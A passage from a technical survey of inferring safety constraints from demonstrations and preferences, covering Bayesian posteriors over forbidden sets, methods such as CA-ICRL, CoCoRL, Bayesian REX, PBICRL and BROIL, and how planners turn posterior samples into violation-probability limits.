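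A new task may well lead through such cells. If all 50 cells on a new route lie off the demonstrator's path, the prior fixes both their marginals and how the prohibitions are related, so it alone determines where the violation probability falls between 0.01 and 0.5. Likewise, the violation probability of route C barely moves from its prior value. If the traveller always took the best permitted route, the trip by B would prove that a is forbidden and leave the probability that c is forbidden exactly at its prior value.

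In an example from Chou and colleagues, one demonstration reveals the left, right and bottom edges of an obstacle but not the top. A prior that favours larger obstacles leads to more cautious paths than a uniform prior does. The range of the prior can matter even more. Suppose the top of the obstacle is known to be at least 1 metre high. If a uniform prior allows heights of up to 2 metres, a drone that flies over the obstacle at 1.95 metres has a 5% probability of violating the constraint. If the prior allows up to 5 metres, the drone must fly at 4.8 metres to have the same probability.

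Methods without a posterior also make an assumption about unvisited cells, but less explicitly. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search tends to leave them permitted, while Papadopoulos and Vouros penalise them as unfamiliar. A violation probability is preferable because it expresses the assumption as a number, provided that readers also see the prior. One way to show the prior's influence is to report the probability under two or three priors. The results will nearly agree for a route through well-travelled areas but differ for one through unvisited areas.

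### A constraint at least as strict as the true one

The violation probability applies to only one policy, and a user might prefer a constraint that is safe for any policy to follow. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, CA-ICRL, that takes a confidence level as an input and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. The paper objects to earlier Bayesian methods that average over the posterior, because the average may not be strict enough. For example, if the smallest safe gap between two cars is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30 metres, the mean of 20 metres has a 50% chance of being too short, while a gap of 28 metres is long enough with 90% confidence.

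CA-ICRL uses a Beta distribution to model φ(τ), the unknown fraction of people who would judge a whole trajectory τ safe. In place of the mean, it uses a low quantile, which at 90% confidence is the 10% quantile. If the distribution has a mean of 0.9 and carries as much information as ten judgements, this quantile is about 0.77. With a hundred judgements and the same mean, it is about 0.86. For a given mean and confidence level, more evidence therefore loosens the constraint.

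A neural network computes the two parameters of the Beta distribution. It compares τ with each expert trajectory and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which serve as fractional counts for "safe" and "unsafe". Training alternates between finding a policy with high reward under the current constraint and adjusting the network to make the expert trajectories more likely. The likelihood uses the quantile in place of φ.

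The training objective depends on the Beta distribution only through this quantile, so an unrestricted network could reach the same constraint at every confidence level by shifting the distribution. Limiting each expert trajectory to one vote prevents this. With ten experts and 90% confidence, even a trajectory that matches all of them gets a quantile of at most 0.81. With 150 experts, the maximum is 0.985. The confidence level therefore makes the learner more cautious when it has little data, but nothing in the objective ensures that a setting of 90% is right nine times out of ten. Subramanian and colleagues support that claim with experiments.

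They tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots with random disturbances, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of trajectories had a violation on four of the robots. The fifth was a pendulum task whose rewards encourage the agent to move towards the forbidden side. Every method had trouble with it, but CA-ICRL had the fewest violations. On a walking robot with 150 expert trajectories, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% lowered both the violation rate and the reward. On the same robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate stayed below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 expert trajectories, and the reward rose with the number of trajectories. CA-ICRL also did better than VICRL and three other methods in two highway simulations built from recordings of human drivers.

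These violation rates are encouraging, but they don't measure the stated confidence, which is how often the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. If the learned constraint were strict enough in 70% of runs and the policy always obeyed it, the average violation rate could not exceed 30%. But a rate below 30% doesn't show that the constraint was strict enough in 70% of runs, because a constraint that is slightly too loose in every run might lead to violations on only 10% of trajectories. A separate calibration test checked the predicted feasibility of 500 trajectories, half of them feasible. CA-ICRL's error was lower than VICRL's on four robots and similar on the pendulum, but this test doesn't measure how often the constraint is strict enough either.

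The problem with marginals also arises at the level of trajectories, because CA-ICRL sets its quantile for each trajectory separately. Suppose there are 50 possible trajectories, each along its own street, and each street is independently forbidden with probability 0.01. At 95% confidence every trajectory passes, since each is permitted with probability 0.99. But the chance that all 50 are permitted, so that this set of permissions is as strict as the true constraints, is only 0.605. To reach 95% for the whole set, the learner would have to close 45 of the 50 streets. A guarantee for every policy at once restricts the learner far more than a bound on the violation probability of the one policy that will run, and an optimiser choosing among all the trajectories tends to find those where the estimate is too permissive.

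Like most of the field, Subramanian and colleagues assume a known reward and experts who never break the constraint. They also state that their method cannot guarantee that the final policy satisfies the true constraint.

### A safe set without a posterior

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee without a prior or a likelihood. Its method, CoCoRL, learns from several demonstrators who pursue different, unknown goals under the same cumulative constraints. Each cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The demonstrators must all be safe but need not be optimal.

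CoCoRL's safety guarantee holds because any mixture of safe policies is also safe. Suppose two policies have feature counts μ₁ and μ₂, and both keep the cost w·μ within the budget ε. A mixture that gives the first policy weight λ has cost λw·μ₁ + (1 − λ)w·μ₂, which is also at most ε. This holds for every w and ε that the demonstrators satisfy, so the learner doesn't need to know them. The convex hull of the demonstrated feature counts, which is the set of all their mixtures, is therefore safe. CoCoRL describes this set with linear inequalities, which serve as inferred costs and budgets, and then uses an ordinary constrained planner to find the best policy for a new reward.

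Suppose one commuter takes the motorway, with feature counts of 20 minutes and one toll, and another takes the back road, with 30 minutes and no toll. CoCoRL accepts any policy that averages 25 minutes and half a toll. It rejects one that averages 26 minutes and 0.3 tolls, because a mix of the two routes with the same tolls would take 27 minutes. The faster policy might break a speed limit, and the two demonstrations cannot rule that out. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies could be guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature counts, some rewards and constraints fit all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe.

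In the three-route example, with the routes themselves as features, a single trip by B gives a hull that contains only B. CoCoRL therefore excludes both A and C, although there is good evidence against A and almost none against C. It does not use a nominal reward, so it cannot account for what the traveller gave up by avoiding A. A posterior can represent this difference in evidence, but its values depend on the prior and on the model of the demonstrator.

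CoCoRL's guarantee covers expected totals. For a hard constraint, this is enough only when the budget is exactly zero and the features record every forbidden step. Otherwise, CoCoRL may accept a policy that enters a restricted zone ten times as often as any demonstrator did, as long as it leaves sooner.

Lindner and colleagues also show why one shared penalty may fail to explain several demonstrators. When the firm allowed one toll every two mornings on average, the right penalty was 10 for the commuter, but it is 20 for a colleague who values time twice as highly. No single penalty fits both people, but the same budget of one toll every two mornings does.

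The experiments compared CoCoRL with methods based on IRL and with an idealised form of imitation that stores the demonstrators' policies and picks the best one for each new reward. In 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit some cells, CoCoRL was safe in every setting, including those with new goals and a change from random to deterministic movement. With more demonstrations, its return approached the best safe return. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies, even when the learner knew the demonstrators' rewards. Imitation matched CoCoRL until the dynamics changed, and then became unsafe. CoCoRL stayed safe because its inequalities apply to the feature counts that a policy produces in the new environment.

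Results were similar in a driving simulation of a four-way intersection, with limits on speed and on the distance to other cars. The IRL policies mostly avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered their reward, but they broke the limits that conflicted with reward. CoCoRL stayed safe and needed around 200 demonstrations to get a high return. With fewer, the hull was often so small that the planner couldn't find a policy inside it, so the car used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward.

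In practice the feature counts are estimates, so the guarantee becomes approximate. Lindner and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded trajectories from each demonstrator, there is a high probability that no cost exceeds its budget by more than a chosen margin. For ten features, three constraints, 100 demonstrators, γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, their formula requires about 43,500 trajectories from each demonstrator.

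## Inferring constraints from preferences between trajectories

The constraint samplers described so far either solve a planning problem or recompute Z(C) for each forbidden set they evaluate, because a demonstration is a choice among everything the demonstrator could have done. If a person instead says which of two finished trajectories is better, the learner only has to model a choice between those two.

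The usual likelihood for such a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(τᵢ ≻ τⱼ | R) = exp(β R(τᵢ)) / (exp(β R(τᵢ)) + exp(β R(τⱼ)))

Here τᵢ ≻ τⱼ means that the person prefers τᵢ to τⱼ, R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, and β again expresses how reliable the person is. The probability depends only on β times the difference R(τᵢ) − R(τⱼ). It is 0.5 if the totals are equal and 0.88 if this product is 2.

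Comparisons can also supply evidence that demonstrations cannot. In the three-route example, one trip by route B gave almost no evidence about cell c, because the traveller had little reason to use route C even if c was permitted. Now the traveller compares route C, which has a return of −6, with a fourth route that has a return of −8 and crosses only permitted cells. With β = 1, someone free to use both would prefer C with probability 0.88. If the traveller prefers the fourth route, the probability that c is forbidden therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.89. But someone must first produce a trajectory through c, usually by simulation if c is dangerous.

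### Bayesian REX

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this likelihood to infer rewards. Its method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns to play Atari games from ranked demonstrations without access to the score. It trains a neural network on the rankings and on side tasks that need no reward, such as predicting the next screen image or estimating how much time separates two images, then freezes all but the last layer. The frozen layers convert each image into 64 features φ(s), and the reward is w·φ(s), where w is the unknown weights of the last layer.

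The total reward of a trajectory is then w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of the features over its steps. The learner computes and stores these sums once, so each MCMC proposal requires only one dot product per trajectory. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which give 66 comparisons, this is 768 multiplications per proposal. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimated that a single sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

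Like Brown and Niekum's method, the learner evaluates a policy under every sampled reward, but it bounds the policy's return instead of its loss. The bound is the 5th percentile of the returns, which is again a VaR. Bounding the loss would require finding the best policy for each sampled reward, which would reintroduce the planning problem. The sampler fixes the reward's scale by keeping the weight vector at length 1.

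The 2020 experiments tested these bounds on policies of known quality. Two policies in the table did nothing, and one was trained on the MAP reward.

| Game and policy | Mean return under the posterior | 5th percentile | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest trained policy | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, strongest trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
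| Breakout, weakest trained policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy had the highest mean return and by far the lowest 5th percentile. It survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped the game. Its mean return was about 0.001 per step and its 5th percentile about −0.016 per step, but this small uncertainty added up over nearly 100,000 steps. Additivity helped because the fault lasted for the whole trajectory.

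The 5th percentile was less reliable in Breakout, where it ranked the do-nothing policy above the weakest trained one and put the best policy last. Brown and colleagues suggest that no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, so the posterior still included rewards that favor hitting only the lower ones. When they added one trajectory from the best policy and one from the do-nothing policy to the ranking, the best policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5.

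Policies trained on the posterior mean reward outscored the best demonstration in all five games tested. Ranked bad trajectories can also replace good demonstrations if there are enough of them. On random 6-by-6 grids, Bayesian IRL received optimal demonstrations, and Bayesian REX received the same number of ranked random trajectories. With two trajectories each, the average policy loss was 0.044 for Bayesian IRL and 1.779 for Bayesian REX. With ten each, the losses were 0.020 and 0.019.

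Brown and colleagues state that their bounds depend on good features, a sampler that explores the posterior well, and accurate preferences. The first condition is especially demanding for constraints. If the frozen network's features do not distinguish a forbidden state from a permitted one, no weight vector can penalise the forbidden state without also penalising the permitted one.

### PBICRL

Papadimitriou and Brown adapted the approach to constraints in Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL). The reward is

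r(s) = (w_n + c ∘ w_p)·φ(s)

where w_n holds the known nominal weights, c has a one for each feature that is a constraint and a zero for the rest, w_p holds the penalties, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The sampler changes one entry of c or w_p at a time and, with known features, can use stored sums as Bayesian REX does.

The person sorts trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, instead of comparing pairs. Every trajectory in a better group then counts as preferred to every trajectory in a worse one. With 60 trajectories in each of three groups, 180 labels produce 10,800 comparisons. This saves the person a lot of work. However, the likelihood treats the comparisons as separate judgements, even though each trajectory appears in 120 of them. One misplaced trajectory therefore counts many times, and the posterior will be narrower than the evidence justifies.

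A ranking also doesn't show how much worse one group is than the next. PBICRL represents this with a margin m for each pair of groups:

P(τᵢ ≻ τⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(m − β(r̄ᵢ − r̄ⱼ)))

where r̄ is a trajectory's average reward per step. Papadimitriou and Brown use the average because demonstrations may differ in length. With no margin, a gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when β = 1. With a margin of 2.9, the same gap gives only 0.52, so the sampler looks for larger penalties.

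Their first test used a point mass moving across a plane with two forbidden regions, whose true penalties were 10 and 100. With all margins at zero, PBICRL identified both regions and recovered penalties fairly close to the true ones. A version without the zeros and ones also penalised two features that were not constraints. The estimate for the worse region improved considerably after the researchers tuned the margins using additional feedback that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between good and bad. They ran the inference with several sets of margins and kept the set whose inferred gaps came closest to this ratio. The ratio matched the group averages under the true weights, so the test assumed an expert who judges severity accurately.

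The second test used a simulated robot arm called Fetch-Reach. The true penalties were 20 and 100, and the feedback was that the two gaps were about equal. In both tests, estimates became more accurate with more demonstrations per group.

The third test concerned the location of a constraint. Two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, received a penalty at every step beyond a line, which lay at position 8 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant. Papadimitriou and Brown compared PBICRL with Gaurav and colleagues' Inverse Constraint Learning, which retrains a policy as it learns, by measuring the squared error in the line's position.

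| | Inverse Constraint Learning | PBICRL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, squared error | 69.74 | 0.073 |
| Ant, squared error | 103.37 | 0.20 |
| HalfCheetah, running time | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |

Converted to distance, the HalfCheetah errors are about 8.4 and 0.3. The older method tended to place the line near the robot's starting position, which explains an error about as large as the true distance. But PBICRL had 100 good trajectories and 100 labelled bad ones for each robot, while the older method had 200 trajectories presented as good, some of which crossed the line. The difference in error therefore reflects the labels as well as the algorithms.

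With only 20 trajectories per group, PBICRL's squared error on HalfCheetah averaged 50.68 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 98.68. Four good runs and one that missed by about 16 units would give roughly these figures. PBICRL returns only the MAP estimate, so a user can't detect such a failure from its output. In the Enduro game, Bayesian REX scored 488 with the posterior mean reward and 135 with the MAP reward. PBICRL also computes no bound for a policy, although Papadimitriou and Brown note that the posterior could be used to design policies that meet safety criteria.

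### One violation among many steps

Averaging the reward per step works well when the robot stays beyond the line. If HalfCheetah spends half of a 500-step trajectory there at a penalty of 50 per step, its average falls by 25, and the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to a person preferring a clean trajectory. But if the robot crosses the line for a single step, the average falls by only 50/500 = 0.1. With β = 1 and everything else equal, the probability that a person prefers the clean trajectory is then only 0.525. In a 50-step trajectory, the same violation would give 0.73.

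A small difference in nominal reward can reverse the prediction. If the violating trajectory earns 0.2 more per step, the model predicts that most people will prefer it. This is reasonable for a cumulative constraint but not for a hard one.

Averaging helps when labels are unreliable. *SafeMIL* (2025), a method for learning costs from rejected trajectories, groups trajectory fragments and gives each group a score that typically reflects its average cost. According to the paper, some mislabelled fragments do little harm if the groups are large enough. But averaging also makes an isolated violation hard to detect.

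If everyone treats one violation as disqualifying, the sampler can fit their agreement only by raising the penalty. After 100 comparisons in which a clean 500-step trajectory always beats one with a single violation, a penalty of 5,000 is about 10²⁸ times as likely as a penalty of 50. The likelihood also has no maximum. If no preferred trajectory spends a larger share of its steps in the forbidden region than the rejected one, raising the penalty never lowers the likelihood, and increases it if any of the shares differ. Margins do not change this, because they only postpone the point at which the curve levels off.

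PBICRL's published algorithm accepts or rejects proposals using only the likelihood, which amounts to a flat prior with no upper limit. When all the preferences agree with the constraint, the penalty therefore has no valid posterior, for the same reason as with demonstrations, and the result depends on where the sampler starts and how long it runs. While an entry of c is zero, its penalty has no effect on the likelihood, so the sampler accepts every change to that penalty.

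A single contrary preference gives the likelihood a finite maximum, but its location is not very meaningful. With 99 comparisons in favour of the clean trajectory and one against, the likelihood peaks at a penalty of about 2,300 for 500-step trajectories and 4,600 for 1,000-step trajectories. The estimate reflects how consistent the answers are and how long the trajectories are. Bayesian REX avoids unlimited weights by fixing the norm of the weight vector at 1, but with a fixed β it then cannot represent a hard constraint.

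### An "any violation" likelihood

An additive score can still rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) prove that it does so if the penalty exceeds 2L times the largest possible absolute reward per step, where L is the trajectory's length. A safe trajectory earns at least −L times that reward, and an unsafe one earns at most L times that reward, less the penalty. For 500 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty must exceed 1,000.

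The right order does not ensure the right probabilities. With a penalty of 1,001, two trajectories at these extremes differ in total by only 1, so the additive model gives the safe one a probability of 0.73. If PBICRL averages over 500 steps, the probability falls to 0.5005. A likelihood for hard constraints can instead depend directly on whether each trajectory enters the forbidden set C:

| Which trajectories enter C | Probability that the person prefers τᵢ |
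|---|---|
| only τⱼ | 1 − ε |
| only τᵢ | ε |
| both or neither | Bradley–Terry on the nominal rewards |

Here ε is the probability that the person makes a mistake or overlooks the violation. There is no penalty to infer, and a uniform prior on ε is valid because ε lies between 0 and 1. This likelihood does not account for how severe a violation is, so it suits only constraints that people regard as absolute. A constant ε may also be unrealistic, since a viewer is more likely to miss a violation that lasts one step than a longer one.

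This likelihood is fast to compute even without additivity. If the candidate cells or features are known, the learner can record once which of them each trajectory enters. For 200 trajectories and 81 cells, the record has 16,200 zeros and ones. Evaluating a proposed set then only requires checking whether it includes any cell or feature that a trajectory enters, which takes about as much computation as a dot product.

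When the forbidden region is unknown, the learner generally has to recheck every state of every trajectory for each proposed region. For 200 trajectories of 500 steps, that means 100,000 checks per proposal, but still no planning. Some shapes require less checking. For a line such as HalfCheetah's, the furthest position in each trajectory is enough to decide whether the trajectory crossed any proposed line. It is not enough for the additive likelihood, which depends on how many steps lie beyond the line.

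As with the two motorway segments, the evidence may show only that at least one of several cells is forbidden. Suppose two cells each have a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, and a person makes five comparisons, each time preferring a trajectory that avoids both cells to an otherwise equal one that crosses both. With ε = 0.05, the probability that at least one cell is forbidden rises to 0.85, but the probability for each cell is only 0.45. A trajectory that crosses just one of the cells would help to show which is forbidden.

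The "any violation" form also reduces the effect of differences in people's goals. Lin and Brown study pooled preferences from people who want different things but share the same safety rules. In one experiment, people with one goal supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward ranked safe trajectories above unsafe ones but also favoured that goal, which would distort a later task with a different goal. In the "any violation" likelihood, goals affect a comparison only when both trajectories are safe or both are unsafe.

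### Safety labels and learned costs

A person can also label a single trajectory as safe or unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask evaluators to mark a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point. This instruction makes the answers more consistent, and it also makes the "any violation" form the right one. Their likelihood for a safe label is a product over steps:

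P(segment is safe) = Π_t p(s_t, a_t)

where p is the estimated probability that a state–action pair is safe. Over long segments, this product shrinks towards zero, which makes training unstable. Like VICRL, it also treats the prohibitions as independent.

Chirra and colleagues therefore replace the likelihood with a simpler objective that gives every state in a segment the segment's label. The learner marks a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, so it may wrongly mark a safe stretch of road that leads to a forbidden bridge. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with feedback on every state, such errors can only overstate a policy's cost, so a policy that looks safe under the learned cost is safe under the true cost.

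For cumulative constraints, comparisons have the opposite problem, because a ranking does not determine an average. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Bradley–Terry models tend to learn symmetric cost distributions, while real costs often have a long upper tail because one accident leads to others. The learner then underestimates the expected cost. Their remedy, the "dead zone", requires the estimated cost of an unsafe trajectory to exceed the limit by a margin. They tested it on simulated navigation tasks:

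| Task and true cost limit | Plain Bradley–Terry: return / cost | With the dead zone: return / cost | Method of Chirra and colleagues: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push an object, 35 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Press buttons, 40 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

The plain model exceeded all three limits, and the method of Chirra and colleagues lost most of the return. The dead zone came closest to the limits. It worked best with a margin of 1, while a margin of 2 made the policies too cautious. Li and colleagues assume that the feedback contains no errors. They also estimate a single cost function, so their method doesn't measure uncertainty about the constraint.

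*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) stays closer to the "any violation" form. Its network assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the probability that the trajectory has not yet broken the constraint, so later steps can never raise this probability. Each factor depends on the whole history up to that point, so the network can represent an unknown budget as well as a forbidden region. The planner then looks for a policy whose trajectories are acceptable with a chosen probability, set at 0.9 in the paper. The network also estimates how uncertain each factor is, but the method uses this estimate only to choose which trajectories to label next. If the network is confidently wrong about the constraint, the planner could therefore accept a policy that breaks it more than 10% of the time.

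A separate safety test can provide some protection without a posterior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains separate reward and cost models, then releases a candidate language model only if a test on held-out data shows with high confidence that it meets the safety threshold. Unlike a constraint posterior, this test doesn't show which constraints remain plausible.

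Other recent work uses Bayesian inference but learns from different data. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers risk from videos of people, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) fits a posterior over constraints to demonstrations. None of these methods computes a violation probability from a posterior fitted to comparisons or safety labels. PBICRL's sampler could supply the samples for this calculation if it used the "any violation" likelihood and kept the whole chain instead of the MAP estimate.

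## Planning with samples from the posterior

A planner that has 1,000 samples from a posterior must still choose one policy. With rewards, it can simply average the samples. If sample i has weights wᵢ, a policy's average value over N samples is

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ·μ(π) = w̄·μ(π)

where w̄ is the mean of the sampled weights. Running an ordinary planner once, on the mean reward, therefore finds the policy with the highest expected value.

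This policy can still do very badly under some samples. Suppose one toll is as bad as 4 minutes of driving with probability 0.9, and as bad as 40 minutes with probability 0.1. The mean is 7.6 minutes, so the motorway has an expected value of −27.6 and beats the back road at −30. But with probability 0.1, the motorway's value is −60.

### Trading the mean against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik's *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL) maximises a weighted sum of two quantities:

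λ · (mean return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

Here CVaR is the average return in the worst 1 − α share of the posterior, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With α = 0.9, CVaR is −60 for the motorway and −30 for the back road, so the planner takes the motorway only if λ is above 0.926.

BROIL finds the best policy with a linear program. Its main variable is u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The return under a sampled reward Rᵢ is then the product Rᵢ·u, which is linear in u. The program is

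maximise λ · (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ·u + (1 − λ) · (σ − Σᵢ zᵢ / ((1 − α)N))

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ·u and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i
- Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

where p₀ is the distribution over starting states. The second condition makes visits to each state match arrivals there, so that u describes a policy the agent can actually follow. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of choosing a.

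The variables σ and zᵢ compute the CVaR. Each zᵢ is the amount by which the return under sample i falls short of σ. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, (1 − α)N is 50. Raising σ by 1 adds 1 to the bracket and subtracts 1/50 for every sample whose return is below σ. The best σ therefore has 50 samples below it, and the bracket equals their average return.

A solver can find the optimum in polynomial time. Solving a 3,600-state grid took about two minutes on a laptop, excluding posterior sampling. Maximising VaR instead would be NP-hard, as Brown, Niekum and Petrik point out. The planner would have to choose which 50 samples to ignore.

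In one experiment, a factory could replace a machine's parts at a known typical cost or let them age, which was cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. The policy that maximised mean reward never replaced the parts. The policy that maximised only CVaR always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate values of λ lowered expected return slightly and improved the worst cases a lot.

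A second experiment used one demonstration that avoided red cells, in a grid where the shortest path from some other states crossed red. The policy that maximised the mean reward took the shortest path. The policy that maximised the CVaR of the return also crossed one red cell, because some samples penalised white cells heavily too, which favoured a short trip. The policy that maximised the CVaR of the return minus the demonstrator's return avoided red completely. The demonstrator had used only white cells, so subtracting its return meant that heavy penalties on white cells no longer lowered the policy's score as much.

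BROIL had better mean returns and worst cases than two earlier methods, one that ignores risk and one that plans for the worst possible reward. But the comparison used the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised for, so this result was almost guaranteed. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics, where the linear program does not apply.

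### Averaging forbidden sets

Samples from a constraint posterior are lists of zeros and ones, and their average is a list of fractions. In the three-route example, the average is 0.888 for cell a, 0 for b and 0.529 for c. This is no longer a forbidden set, since a route cannot respect 0.888 of a ban. It becomes a cost once the planner multiplies it by a penalty P:

| Route | Expected return with penalty P |
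|---|---|
| A | −2 − 0.888P |
| B | −4 |
| C | −6 − 0.529P |

Route B is best for any penalty P above 2.25. If roadworks close B, the planner takes A when P is below about 11 and C when P is above that. The planner never reports that there is no acceptable route, even though A and C are each more likely to be forbidden than permitted.

The penalty P also sets how much risk the planner accepts. If a cell is forbidden with probability 0.01 and crossing it adds 2 units of return, the planner avoids the cell only if P exceeds 200.

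BROIL can use penalised samples without modification. At λ = 0 and α = 0.95, violations make up a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so the planner avoids the same cell once P exceeds 10. A more cautious λ or α therefore acts like a larger penalty, and the user still has to choose P.

Randomising also affects rewards and hard constraints differently. Suppose an obstacle blocks one of two gaps, each with probability 0.5. Always taking the left gap has an expected penalty of P if the left gap is blocked and 0 if the right one is. Choosing a gap by coin toss has an expected penalty of P/2 in both cases, so its CVaR is −P/2 instead of −P, and BROIL ranks it higher. But the probability of hitting the obstacle is still 0.5, because the coin toss only spreads the risk evenly over the two hypotheses.

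Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make a Bayesian agent cautious about everything unfamiliar by giving it a prior that allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, a novel plan offers little gain and a possible large loss. A trusted mentor takes over when the highest value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below. If a situation would bring −L forever with probability q and a reward of 1 otherwise, this happens once q reaches 2/(1 + L), or 1% for L = 199. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple, checkable event before a mentor has done so. L works like a penalty, but the agent doesn't infer any constraint. It also avoids harmless novelty,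 its safety depends on the mentors, and the theory uses an ideal prior that no computer can evaluate exactly.

### Four planning rules

A planner can instead turn the samples into a condition that the policy must meet. Suppose 1,000 samples describe four routes across a town, and the planner must choose one:

| Route | Return | Doubtful cells, each forbidden with probability 0.04 | Expected forbidden cells | Violation probability |
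|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park path | −2 | 10, independent | 0.4 | 0.335 |
| Estate road | −4 | 10, all under one rule | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Bridge | −6 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Ring road | −10 | none | 0 | 0 |

With every limit set at 0.05, four plausible rules choose four different routes:

| Rule | Route chosen |
|---|---|
| Avoid every cell forbidden in any sample | Ring road |
| Avoid cells whose probability of being forbidden is above 0.05 | Park path |
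| Keep the expected number of forbidden cells at or below 0.05 | Bridge |
| Keep the violation probability at or below 0.05 | Estate road |

A policy that avoids every cell forbidden by any sample breaks none of the sampled constraints. This also limits the true violation probability, though less tightly than if the planner had chosen its route without using the samples. A route chosen that way with a violation probability above 1% has about a 0.004% chance of avoiding every cell forbidden by 1,000 independent samples. If the planner instead uses the samples to choose among 1,000 candidate routes, the chance that at least one route this risky passes is at most 4.3%. The union of the sampled sets is a single forbidden set, so one run of an ordinary planner is enough.

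However, the union grows with the number of samples. A cell with a 0.1% probability of being forbidden is forbidden in at least one of 1,000 samples with probability 0.63, and in at least one of 10,000 almost certainly. Drawing more samples from the same posterior can therefore block the last open route, even though the evidence hasn't changed. If movement is random, even a small chance of entering the union rules out a policy.

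A threshold on each cell's probability avoids this problem and needs only one planning run, but it gives no useful guarantee about a whole route. The park path passes because each cell is below 0.05, yet it breaks a constraint in a third of cases. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.05 over ten cells, the threshold would have to be 0.005, which would leave only the ring road.

A strict safety threshold can put most of a map off-limits to a planner. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, measured this for a quadrotor flying around two box-shaped obstacles. When a state counted as safe if its expected constraint value was acceptable, 3.2% of states were falsely marked safe and 1.6% falsely marked unsafe. Requiring about 99% confidence for each state cut the share falsely marked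 safe to 0.14% but raised the share falsely marked unsafe to 87%. Most of the falsely marked states were far from any demonstration, so caution there is reasonable, but a new task may still require crossing them.

A limit on expected cost applies to the whole route and, by Boole's inequality, also keeps the probability of a violation below the same limit. However, it rejects the estate road because it counts one rule ten times. Tiny probabilities can also exceed the limit on a long enough route, since 100 cells at 0.001 each add up to 0.1, which is above a limit of 0.05. If every route to the goal exceeds the limit, the planner finds no route.

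Expected costs fit into a linear program because, for a sampled cost function cᵢ and budget ε, the condition cᵢ·u ≤ ε is linear in BROIL's variable u. Limiting the average cost adds one such condition, while enforcing every sampled cumulative constraint adds 1,000. Limiting only the average can be too weak. A policy whose true cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 meets a budget of 1 on average but has a 50% chance of exceeding it. Enforcing all the samples can be too strict, because one sample that no policy can satisfy makes the whole problem infeasible.

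For cumulative constraints, BROIL's treatment of CVaR offers a compromise. The planner keeps the average cost over the worst 5% of samples within the budget, which guarantees that the plan satisfies the constraint in at least 95% of the samples. This condition is still linear. For a hard constraint, though, the budget is zero and costs are never negative, so the worst 5% can average zero only if every sample has zero cost. The compromise then becomes the strictest rule, which is to avoid every cell forbidden in any sample.

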